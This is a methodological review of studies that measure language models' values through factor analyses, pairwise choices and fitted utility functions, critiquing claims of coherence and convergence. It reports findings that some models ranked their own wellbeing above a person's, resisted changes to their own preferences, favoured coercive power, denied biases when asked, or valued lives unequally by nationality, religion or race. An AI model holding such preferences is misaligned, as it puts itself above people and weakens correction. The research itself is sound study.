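Ye, Zhang and colleagues offer two results as evidence that the factors are stable and useful. For the first, they measured 17 models under a default prompt with two different sets of questions, one from the psychological tests and one designed to provoke harmful answers. On average, a model's two factor profiles correlated at 0.87. The correlation was above 0.7 for 16 of the models and only 0.186 for an early version of Mistral 7B. This suggests that most models keep the same priorities across both sets, but a profile contains only five numbers. If nearly all models score high on Social Responsibility and low on Risk-Taking, the correlation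 will be high even if the factors barely distinguish one model from another. To show that the factors themselves are stable, the researchers would have to repeat the component analysis on the second set and find the same groups.

For the second result, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict which of two models would score higher on a safety benchmark. It was right 87% of the time with the five factors, 81% with Schwartz's four broad groups and 74% with his ten values. Accuracy varied a lot between random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 9 to 16 percentage points. Ye, Xie and colleagues had already reported 85.6% with the best of four older value theories, so the new factors improved little on that. The value scores also came from responses to the safety benchmark's own prompts, so refusing a dangerous request is likely to raise a model's scores on both Rule-Following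 and safety.

### How well the five factors fit

In a confirmatory factor analysis, Ye, Zhang and colleagues compared their five factors with both versions of Schwartz's theory:

| | Five factors | Schwartz, four groups | Schwartz, ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The five factors have a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.68, which means that they remove about two-thirds of the misfit of a baseline model in which no values are related. This is well below the usual standard of 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity. Psychologists usually look for an RMSEA of 0.06 or less and consider anything above 0.10 poor. The five factors do best on CFI and worst on RMSEA, and they miss the usual standard on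 both.

The two indices disagree because of the baseline. When there are many measured values and few factors,

CFI ≈ 1 − (RMSEA of the model / RMSEA of the baseline)².

Solving this for the baseline gives about 0.21 for the five factors, 0.15 for Schwartz's four groups and 0.13 for his ten values. A baseline doesn't group the values, so these figures would be the same if all three tests had scored the same values on the same responses. The tests evidently used different data, and by this calculation the five factors have a higher CFI only because their baseline is worse.

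Ye, Zhang and colleagues built their factors on half of the data and tested them on the other half, but they tested Schwartz's theory on all of it. Using separate halves is good practice, although the two halves almost certainly share models and prompts. The researchers also used an embedding model to sort the values into Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning, so sorting errors may have lowered his theory's scores.

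The poor fit could have several causes. The test assumes that each value belongs to only one factor and that values in the same group are related only through that factor. But equity and equality are near-synonyms and probably correlate more strongly than a shared factor would explain, and honesty, which is in the Social Responsibility group, might belong partly to Rationality. Either problem would lower the fit even if there were exactly five broad themes. Missing factors would also lower it, and the fit indices don't distinguish between these causes. Five is therefore best understood as the number of broad themes that the researchers found reliable enough to keep.

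### Differences between models or between prompts?

The main reason to doubt the five factors is that most of the data describe models playing a character. Of the 21 prompts, one was the ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the other 20 were value anchors of the kind Rozen and colleagues used. Only 33 of the 693 rows therefore describe a model's default behaviour.

With every model answering under every prompt, the covariances in the table (the unstandardised form of correlations) split into three parts:

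total = differences between model averages + differences between prompt averages + differences in how models react to prompts.

A principal component analysis of the whole table uses the total, so it would find factors even if all 33 models were identical. In that case, the first and third parts would be zero, and all the factors would come from the prompts.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues reply that a prompt favouring power does not determine how power relates to self-direction. This may be true of one prompt, but a set of anchors spread around the Schwartz circle is enough to create such correlations. They also argue that their factors correlate only weakly or moderately with Schwartz's values. But Risk-Taking correlates at −0.78 with security, −0.72 with conformity and 0.60 with self-direction, so it looks a lot like Schwartz's axis from openness to conservation. Rationality is a better candidate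 for a new factor, since its highest correlation with any Schwartz value is 0.47. Their strongest defence is that people often give models roles to play, so it is useful to know how values vary across roles.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of the variance comes from the prompts, but other studies suggest that most of it could. Chang and colleagues combined five models with five personas, including a Taoist and a corporate assistant, and scored all 25 combinations for kindness. Models accounted for 21% of the variance and personas for 79%, which includes cases where a persona affected one model more than another. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven models play people with different levels of attention-deficit symptoms. The assigned level explained 92.3% of the variance in the models' questionnaire answers, and the choice of model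 explained 0.3%. That study did not measure values, and its personas differed in the trait it measured, so they were almost certain to explain a large share of the variance. The same is true of prompts that name values in a study that measures values.

Prompts can change the structure of models' answers as well as their averages. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, the questionnaire items on which models disagreed less when answering as a typical human also tended to lose more of their loading, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.215). Han and colleagues distinguish neurons active in both default and prompted value expression from neurons specific to one of them. Factors found in role-play may therefore only partly describe default behaviour.

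The existing table is enough to separate the two sources. Researchers could analyse the 33 default rows alone, then the 33 model averages, then the 21 prompt averages. The five factors would describe the roles models can play if they appeared only in the prompt averages, and how models differ without an assigned role if they also appeared in the default rows. Contreras's five factors held up in a similar check when he reduced his table to one average row per model. With only 33 rows the estimates would be rough, but they would still show which interpretation is closer.

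### Choosing the number by prediction

Scree plots and reliability both favour large, broad factors. Another approach is to hide part of the data, fit the rest with different numbers of dimensions, and choose the number that best predicts the hidden part. This method keeps a dimension if it improves the predictions, even if it explains little variance.

Chang and colleagues use this rule in EigenBench. They start with a group of models, a set of questions taken mostly from an online forum, and a "constitution", a written list of criteria for, say, universal kindness, conservatism or deep ecology. Two models answer a question without seeing the criteria. A third model acts as judge. Without knowing which models wrote the answers, it comments on each and decides which fits the criteria better, or declares a tie. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as ties.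 Seven people also judged responses for kindness, and they differed from the models about as much as from one another.

The statistical model gives each judged model j a list of d numbers, vⱼ, called its *disposition*. It gives each judge i another list of d numbers, uᵢ, called its *lens*, which describes how much the judge cares about each aspect of the answers. Leaving ties aside, the probability that judge i prefers model j's answer to model k's is

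exp(uᵢ·vⱼ) / [exp(uᵢ·vⱼ) + exp(uᵢ·vₖ)],

where uᵢ·vⱼ means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose that the two aspects of kindness are warmth and honesty. A judge with the lens (1, 0) would look only at warmth and a judge with the lens (0, 1) only at honesty, so they could rank the same models quite differently. With d = 1, all judges interpret the constitution in the same way and differ only in how strongly they prefer one answer to another. With d = N, every judge can have an entirely separate ranking.

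In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures who judged one another's kindness. A two-dimensional fit arranged the figures by how they judged, from secular ones such as Richard Feynman and Lenin to religious ones such as Pope Francis. The judges used the same criteria but apparently interpreted them differently.

Chang and colleagues chose the number of dimensions, d, that best predicted the hidden verdicts. This was often N, the largest number that could help, though in small groups of models two dimensions predicted almost as well. In a group of 37 models with 140,000 comparisons, the predictions improved until d reached about 30 and then levelled off.

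The products uᵢ·vⱼ form a table with one row for each judge and one column for each judged model, and d is the number of dimensions needed to reproduce that table. This number depends on how judges disagree about a single constitution, and a value that no judge notices adds nothing to it. Because d measures something different, it does not directly challenge a count of three or five.

The number of dimensions can also come out far too high. Suppose that all 37 judges agree about everything except that each slightly prefers its own answers. The table then consists of 37 identical rows with a small bonus added along the diagonal. Reproducing that diagonal takes about as many dimensions as there are models, so one simple bias would look like more than 30 dimensions. Testing on the hidden verdicts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same judges made them and the bias would help to predict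 them. Some verdicts may also be near-copies of one another, since a judge gives a separate verdict on each of the eight kindness criteria for the same pair of answers. If a random split put some of these verdicts in the hidden set and others in the fitted set, extra dimensions would look more useful than they are.

EigenBench still gives some evidence that small dimensions can be real. Adding dimensions beyond the first two improves predictions of held-out verdicts, which would not happen if those dimensions were all random noise. Some of the improvement probably comes from style or self-preference. Researchers could estimate how much by excluding comparisons that involve the judge's own answer and holding out whole questions instead of single verdicts.

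The same rule would work on the table of 693 subjects and 123 values. Researchers could set aside all the data from several models, find components in the remaining data, and use part of each held-out model's scores to predict the rest. If predictions stopped improving after five components, that would be much stronger evidence for five factors than a bend in a scree plot. If they kept improving up to 20 or 30 components, the smaller components would also describe real differences in the scores, including some that the reliability rule had removed.

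## Pairwise choices and fitted utility functions

Researchers who study forced choices look for one set of utilities that would explain all of a model's picks, and they judge the result by how well it predicts answers that were not used to fit it. The best-known study of this kind, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., NeurIPS 2025), concluded that language models have coherent preferences, that coherence grows with capability, and that capable models have similar preferences.

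### From picks to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues presented the two options in each prompt as observations about the state of the world. Their 500 outcomes include the model receiving $10 or a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or chief technology officer of Google, the United States adopting a carbon tax, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The main text describes 18 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, while an appendix lists 33 models for most experiments. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

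Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the researchers usually asked each question ten times, so covering every pair would have been expensive. They chose pairs adaptively instead:

1. They compared each outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others and fitted a first set of utilities.
2. Among the remaining pairs, they looked for those whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons.
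3. They asked about a batch of these pairs, refitted the utilities, and went back to step 2.

This method gave more accurate results than choosing the same number of pairs at random. A researcher learns very little from asking about the asteroid and the kayak, but asking about a kayak and a horse could change both fitted utilities.

The utilities come from a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a normal distribution of utilities with its own mean μ and variance σ². On each question, the language model acts as if it drew one utility for each outcome and picked the higher. The probability that it picks x over y is then

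P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose that a 10% fall in global poverty has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.3, and a kayak has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.7. The means differ by 1.2, the variances add up to 1, and Φ(1.2) is 0.88, so the language model should pick the fall in poverty 88% of the time. If both variances were four times as large, the result would be Φ(0.6), or 73%.

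The fitted utility function always predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will be chosen more than half the time, whatever the variances. It therefore can't reproduce a cycle in which a language model usually picks x over y, y over z and z over x. Any real cycles show up as prediction errors.

### Three measures of coherence

Most of the results are trends with "scale", which here usually means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, rather than its number of parameters. Models with higher scores also tend to be larger and newer, and they are probably more reliable at following an instruction to answer only "A" or "B". The trends don't show which of these differences causes them.

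As scores rise, models become more decisive, meaning their choice probabilities lie further from 50%. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model could be just as decisive if its preferences between pairs were random, so they also looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely each model was to give cyclic answers. Coin tosses would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%.

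The third measure is held-out accuracy. The researchers fitted utilities to some of the pairs and checked how often those utilities predicted which option a model picked more often in the other pairs. Accuracy also improved with scale.

A fall in noise could explain all three trends. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the noise in each comparison (the square root in the formula) is 1. A cycle then occurs about 16% of the time. Cutting the noise to a quarter of that lowers the rate to about 0.05%. The choices also become more decisive and easier to predict, although the underlying order hasn't changed. Small models may therefore have preferences as orderly as those of large models but express them less reliably.

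### Lotteries and means to an end

A utility function should also cover uncertain outcomes. Under the *expected utility* rule, a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 0.8 and $0 a utility of 0.2, a 50–50 lottery between them should have a utility of 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options, fitted the lotteries' utilities to the models' choices, and measured the average gap between each lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility. The gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores.

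The gap also narrowed for *implicit lotteries*, where the model has to supply the probabilities. One example is a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their probabilities. Across models, the gap correlated at −0.68 with MMLU scores. Arithmetic on numbers in the prompt can't explain this result, because the prompt contains no probabilities. But part of the good fit may be automatic, because a sensible chooser will rarely value a lottery above its best prize or below its worst. If several Democratic candidates have similar utilities, the gap is therefore unlikely to be large. Assigning each lottery a random utility between those of its best and worst prizes would give a baseline.

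The researchers also looked for *instrumental values*, the value things have because of what they lead to. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one scenario, working hard might lead to promotion with a probability of 70%, and not working hard with a probability of 20%. If promotion is worth 1 and no promotion 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. For each scenario, the researchers looked for the two final-state values that best explained the fitted utilities of all four states. The remaining error fell with scale. It was much higher when they used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

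If the utilities of means follow from the utilities of ends, as this result suggests, two numbers determine four and the model has fewer independent values. But people generally approve of both hard work and promotion, so a model that rated every phrase by how favourably people write about it would also fit the realistic probabilities better than the reversed ones. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by making the promotion lead to a dreadful job and checking whether the utility of hard work fell.

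Simple formulas also link some of the utilities. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to 60 months, a hyperbolic curve with one free parameter fitted its choices closely. Logarithmic curves fitted the utilities of different numbers of lives well enough for the researchers to calculate exchange rates between groups of people. These formulas reduce the number of utilities that can vary independently, but they relate different amounts of the same good, so they don't determine how much one good is worth relative to another.

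### Always choosing "A"

When two outcomes are close, some models give the same letter whichever outcome comes first. GPT-4o leans towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which turns these answers into 50–50 ties. They argue that a fixed letter is a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Averaging also improved held-out accuracy for a wide range of models.

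Critics objected online that the order of the options sometimes affected an answer more than their content did. They argued that averaging over the orders hides this bias and makes weak preferences look meaningful. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) distinguishes two general ways that an option's position can affect a choice. Position can break a tie when the model has no clear preference, or it can distort the choice by overriding a preference the model has.

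The car example and the better fit don't settle the matter, because a real preference combined with a pull towards whichever option comes first could produce both. Suppose a model's preference for x has strength d and the pull has strength b, both in the units inside Φ. The model picks x with probability Φ(d + b) when x is first and Φ(d − b) when x is second. With d = 0.3 and b = 2, these probabilities are 99% and 4%, which average 52%. Without the pull, the model would pick x 62% of the time, so averaging makes a weak but real preference look like indifference. With d = 4 and the same pull, the model picks x at least 98% of the time in both orders, much as GPT-4o did with $10,000. Averaging also improves the fit under these assumptions, because the pulls in the two orders offset each other.

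The average still rises with d, so a constant pull shrinks the gaps between utilities but preserves their order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position matters most when two options are close in utility. Both accounts predict this, since a pull can hardly change a choice probability that is near 0% or 100%.

Testing more prices would be better. Someone who is indifferent between a car and $3,000 but prefers $5,000 to $3,000 should prefer $5,000 to the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $2,000 and at $5,000, indifference could not explain its answers. Either the order of the options would be overriding a preference, or the model would have no settled preference over that whole range.

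Researchers can also measure position bias instead of averaging it out. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) added a term for position to its statistical model and found large position biases in several of the 20 language models tested. Researchers can also let models decline to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), the differences between countries in a ranking largely disappeared once a neutral answer was available.

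### Do models converge?

Mazeika and colleagues compared models' fitted utilities using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. As MMLU scores rose, models' utilities became more similar and the spread among models with neighbouring scores shrank, which the researchers call *utility convergence*. For instance, more capable models tended to give lower utility to coercive power and to large changes in their own preferences, though a few high-scoring models still favoured coercive power.

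The researchers suggest that overlap in pre-training data, the text from which models first learn, causes the convergence, but they did not test this hypothesis against others. Developers also train their assistants towards similar standards of behaviour, which could have the same effect.

Less noise would also make models appear to converge. Random error multiplies the correlation between two sets of measurements by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities (the shares of variance that aren't noise). If the true utilities of two weak models correlate at 0.9 but each set of measurements has a reliability of only 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.36. With a reliability of 0.95 it would be 0.86, even if the true utilities stayed the same. Researchers could correct for this by fitting each model's utilities twice, on separate answers, and measuring how well the two sets agree.

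The similarity between two models' utilities also depends on which outcomes are on the list. For example, half the outcomes might be plainly good, with utilities averaging 2, and half plainly bad, with utilities averaging −2. Within each half, utilities have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each outcome is as far above the average for one model as it is below the average for the other. The two models' utilities would still correlate at 0.88, even though their preferences within each half are exactly opposite.

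Convergence between models can disappear when each choice is between two values that both have some appeal. Tim, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, tested models on 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other, using 3,302 values from Claude's real conversations. In one question, a volunteer on a child abuse case asks how the police recover deleted files, which sets legal justice against experience sharing. The value that a model's response expressed more strongly won. Tim then ranked the values with a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the Thurstonian model but assumes equal noise for every item. The rankings for Claude and Grok correlated negatively.

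A single ranking also predicted some models' choices much better than others'. It correctly predicted 88.1% of hidden contests for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini. The data are limited, with an average of about 27 contests per value.

A difference in how often Claude and Grok decline requests could explain much of the negative correlation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical details in the deleted-files example and scored 0 out of 6 for experience sharing and 2 out of 6 for legal justice. If Claude declines many requests that Grok fulfils, hundreds of value labels related to caution will rank high for Claude and low for Grok. The negative correlation contradicts a general claim of convergence, but it doesn't show that the two models disagree in thousands of separate ways.

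Newer data are also mixed. Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer or which of two work tasks to begin. For ten types of question, such as explaining a concept or giving relationship advice, the median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79. For tasks from nine industries, correlations were mostly around 0.5 to 0.6, and several were near zero or slightly negative. More capable models agreed more with one another than with weaker ones, and the weaker ones also agreed among themselves, which looks more like two clusters than steady convergence on one set of preferences.

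For the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3 and other recent models to choose between people, companies and countries. They presented each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the model's pick changed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites the dashboard as evidence that models rank the world almost identically, while Phan and colleagues emphasise "clear differences" in who AIs favour. Both claims can be true if the models favour some people and countries over others but largely agree on which ones.

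### A left–right axis

Mazeika and colleagues also used forced choices to fit utilities for 150 policies on matters such as healthcare, education and immigration. One policy was to abolish the federal death penalty and encourage the states to do the same. In a principal component analysis of these utilities, the first axis clearly ran from the political left to the right, and most language models were close together on the left.

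Besides language models, the table included over 30 politicians and party averages, whose utilities came from Llama 3.3 70B answering as, for example, Joe Biden. The simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Because the language models clustered together and the simulated politicians were far apart, the first axis mostly describes how Llama portrays American politicians. It is therefore weak evidence that the political values of language models differ mainly along one dimension.

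Language models could differ from one another on other questions, perhaps privacy or regulation, with little effect on the first axis. Analyzing the language models alone would show whether they do. In any case, this map, like Kirgis's map of moral judgments, gives two components without their share of the variance, so it can't be used to count dimensions.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members had profiles from US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its position on the map moved away from the cluster on the left. So pre-training doesn't make the shared position unavoidable, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model's other values stayed the same.

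### Does coherence still rise with capability?

Researchers have since repeated the procedure on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4% across seven of these models. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) had GPT-5.1 choose between every pair of 144 teaching scenarios (10,296 pairs). Only 0.22% of the sampled triples were cycles, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the model's choices.

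Wang and colleagues tested the trend from *Utility Engineering* on 20 models. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index because many recent models score near the top of MMLU. The models' scores on the index ranged from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT-5.4). Each model also had to carry out the task it picked. As in *Utility Engineering*, models with higher scores had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Less noise in the more capable models would again be enough to explain this.

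Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome desirable and three with more. Each outcome and its variants formed a seven-step ladder, and they kept 100 ladders after several checks. They compared every step with each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one when both are compared with the same unrelated outcome. On average, this held across the whole ladder in only 59.5% of cases.

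| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and small model, scored 60.0%, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning before answering helped every model except GLM-4.5. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not grow with scale and that earlier work overstated it.

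The pass rate exaggerates the disagreement with earlier studies, because even one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. If the six upward moves between steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of them went the right way. This is close to the accuracy other researchers report for fitted utilities.

The measure also favours models whose choices don't depend on the ladder. A model that always picks the rival, whatever the step, never shows a dip and passes every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of cases (58.0%) with a statistically clear rise from worse versions to better ones. The untuned base version of GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1% of the time, although a curve that only rises fitted its choices as well as almost any other model's. The researchers read its preferences from exact probabilities,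 so even a tiny dip counted against it. The ladders reveal inconsistencies that random pairs of outcomes would miss, but they are weak evidence on whether coherence rises with capability.

Some failures of coherence may come from a mixture of different orderings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models every pair from each of four 50-item lists: jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, American cities to compare by population, and isotopes to compare by half-life. They tested for *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if a model picks x over y and y over z, each at least half the time, it picks x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All the models violated this condition, even when the wording and the order of options stayed fixed.

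Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single ordering, however noisy, could explain the choices is too strong, because their test assumes the same noise distribution for every item. *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose that x has a mean of 1 and y a mean of 0.5, both with a variance of 0.05, and that z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The Thurstonian formula then gives 94% for x over y, 60% for y over z and 69% for x over z. These probabilities break the test's condition even though they come from a single ordering with independent noise.

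Cycles in a model's preferences are more damaging because no set of Thurstonian utilities can produce them. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose instead that each answer comes from one of several orderings, each with its own probability. For the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human answers. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. If this is right, a single utility function fitted to a model with several orderings is an average that may match none of them, and a full description would need several sets of utilities. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated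 noise could look the same in their data, and they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

The number of orderings did not fall steadily as capability increased, either. Gemma 4 31B needed fewer orderings than the older, smaller Gemma 3 12B for the dilemmas (1.0 against 1.9) but more for jokes (3.1 against 1.0).

Some models' answers to simple factual questions also took several orderings to describe. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Incomplete knowledge can evidently produce the same pattern as competing values.

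### Obvious answers

Many of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* have an obvious place on a scale from good to bad. Suppose that a model sorts outcomes into k equally large tiers, from plainly terrible to plainly wonderful, and always picks the higher tier. For each pair within a tier, it tosses a coin once and sticks to the result. Three random outcomes share a tier with probability 1/k², and only then can they form a cycle, with probability 1/4. Two outcomes share a tier with probability 1/k, and fitted utilities can predict only about half of those picks. For a long list of outcomes, therefore,

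cycle rate ≈ 1/(4k²) and accuracy ≈ 1 − 1/(2k).

With just five tiers, this model would have a cycle rate of 1% and an accuracy of 90%. It would also be perfectly decisive, but would have no coherent preferences between outcomes of similar appeal.

Autenrieth's scenarios have such tiers by design. One third embody a teaching principle, one third are neutral and one third contradict the principle, so two thirds of the pairs contain scenarios from different tiers. A model whose choices depended only on the tiers would have an accuracy of about 84% and a cycle rate of 2.7%. GPT-5.1 did clearly better on both, so its preferences must have had a finer order than the three tiers.

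A model could arrive at such an order just by learning which outcomes people generally consider better. This would explain why coherence rises with scores on a test of knowledge, and why knowledgeable models agree with one another. It also fits the ladder results, where the pass rate among models with reasoning was 89% for outcomes about life and species, on which most people agree, but 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom.

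Chawla and colleagues needed only one ordering to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers about city populations, and that ordering reflects what the model knows about cities, not how much it likes them. A utility function that fits a model's choices well could likewise reflect what the model knows about human preferences. Researchers could test this by asking each model which of two outcomes most people would prefer, setting aside the pairs where that answer matches the model's own choice, and checking whether the remaining choices still form a consistent order.

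Common knowledge can't easily explain a model's consistent choices on questions where people disagree. The 23 education experts who helped Autenrieth develop the scenarios split roughly evenly over whether an AI tutor should respond to students' emotions. GPT-5.1 consistently favoured the emotionally responsive scenarios. It may have learned this position from its developer's training rather than from general agreement about good teaching. Either way, it is a position on a contested question, and a model with a different position could still rank all the obvious outcomes in the same order.

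## How preferences change with wording, answer options and task

A fitted utility function describes a model's choices under one kind of prompt. A different wording could change how much more the model appears to value one outcome than another, even if the order of the outcomes stays the same. The best-known dispute about this concerns the *exchange rates* in *Utility Engineering*. An exchange rate is the amount of one good that has the same fitted utility as a given amount of another.

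### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues combined each good, such as the lives of people in a given country, with a range of quantities. They fitted a utility to every combination in the usual way. For each good X they then fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities of its different quantities N:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

They dropped goods for which the curve fitted poorly. Two amounts have equal value when their curves give the same utility. If both goods have the same slope a, then

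N₁ / N₂ = exp( (b₂ − b₁) / a ).

If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on the amounts, and the researchers combined comparisons in both directions to get a single figure.

GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues called these biases "deeply ingrained" and noted that the model may deny them when asked directly.

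Because the formula is exponential, a mild preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose that a is 0.2, the gap between the two curves is 0.46, and the noise in each comparison is 1. The exchange rate is then ten to one, but the model picks one Japanese person over one American only 68% of the time. The rate is high mainly because a is so small that saving ten times as many people barely raises the utility. This insensitivity to numbers would also be a serious fault, but a different one from strong national bias.

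A blogger applied a similar method to newer models in late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that saving a white person from terminal illness was worth an eighth as much as saving a black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 valued all racial groups almost equally except white people, whose lives it valued at a twentieth of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave much the same result. Only Grok 4 Fast valued people almost equally across both race and sex. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano differed noticeably from GPT-5, so these valuations can vary even among one developer's models.

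The follow-up also accidentally tested wording, because its categories included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens". Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first in the immigration list and "illegal aliens" next to last. GPT-5 valued the lives of undocumented immigrants about as much as those of legal immigrants, and roughly eleven times as much as those of illegal aliens. Both names refer to the same people, so no utility function over states of the world could produce this gap, and the wording must have affected the choices.

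### Lives or news about lives?

The prompt in *Utility Engineering* calls the options "observations". A critic who reran the released code argued that a model may therefore be comparing two pieces of news instead of deciding who lives.

Suppose one news report says that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria against the odds, and a second says the same of someone in the United States. Malaria is common in Nigeria but very rare in the United States, so only the second report suggests that an outbreak may have begun. A person who valued all lives equally could still prefer to hear the first.

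The critic then changed the prompt to state who would die under each option. For example, one option might be that 600 Christians survive and 500 Muslims die, and the other that the 500 Muslims survive and the 600 Christians die. The table shows GPT-4o's exchange rates under both wordings, with a Japanese life as the unit for nationality and an atheist life as the unit for religion.

| Life saved | Original wording | Deaths stated |
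|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japanese | 1 | 1 |
| American | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Atheist | 1 | 1 |
| Christian | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The order stayed the same in both groups, but the gaps shrank a lot. One Japanese life was valued at 6.2 American lives under the original wording and 1.7 under the new one.

The claim about GPT-4o's selfishness may also depend on wording. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the critic found that extra years of healthy life were worth much more when they went to "you" than when a note added that "you" meant an AI assistant. They were worth even less when the prompt mentioned only an AI assistant, without "you". The model may not have interpreted "you" on its own as meaning an AI.

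*Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the focus on observations was deliberate. The author argued that learning that some people in a country have a terminal illness reveals little else about that country, because people die of terminal illness everywhere. A version of the prompt that described people "who would otherwise die" had reportedly given similar results. But the author agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported, without giving figures, that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. The author compared answers with and without reasoning to slow and fast thinking in people, and argued that both can be real utilities.

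The argument from news has some merit for malaria but is weaker for terminal illness. It is weaker still for religion, since a Christian's illness is little evidence of an outbreak among Christians. Yet stating the deaths shrank the religious gap at least as much as the national one, and the reply doesn't explain why.

Both gaps could also arise if a group's name slightly shifts a model's choice, whatever happens to the group's members. Under the original wording, each option names one group, so the shift counts towards the value of that group's lives. Under the new wording, both options name both groups, so the shift cancels out. The gap between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" looks like an effect of this kind. Researchers could test this explanation by naming both groups in each option without saying that anyone dies.

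### Offering a neutral answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell changed the answer options instead of the outcomes. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another. They covered every pair of the 11 countries in the exchange-rate analysis, in both orders, and repeated the procedure three times. On a four-point scale with no middle option, some countries scored higher than others, as in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle option every time, so all 11 countries scored the same.

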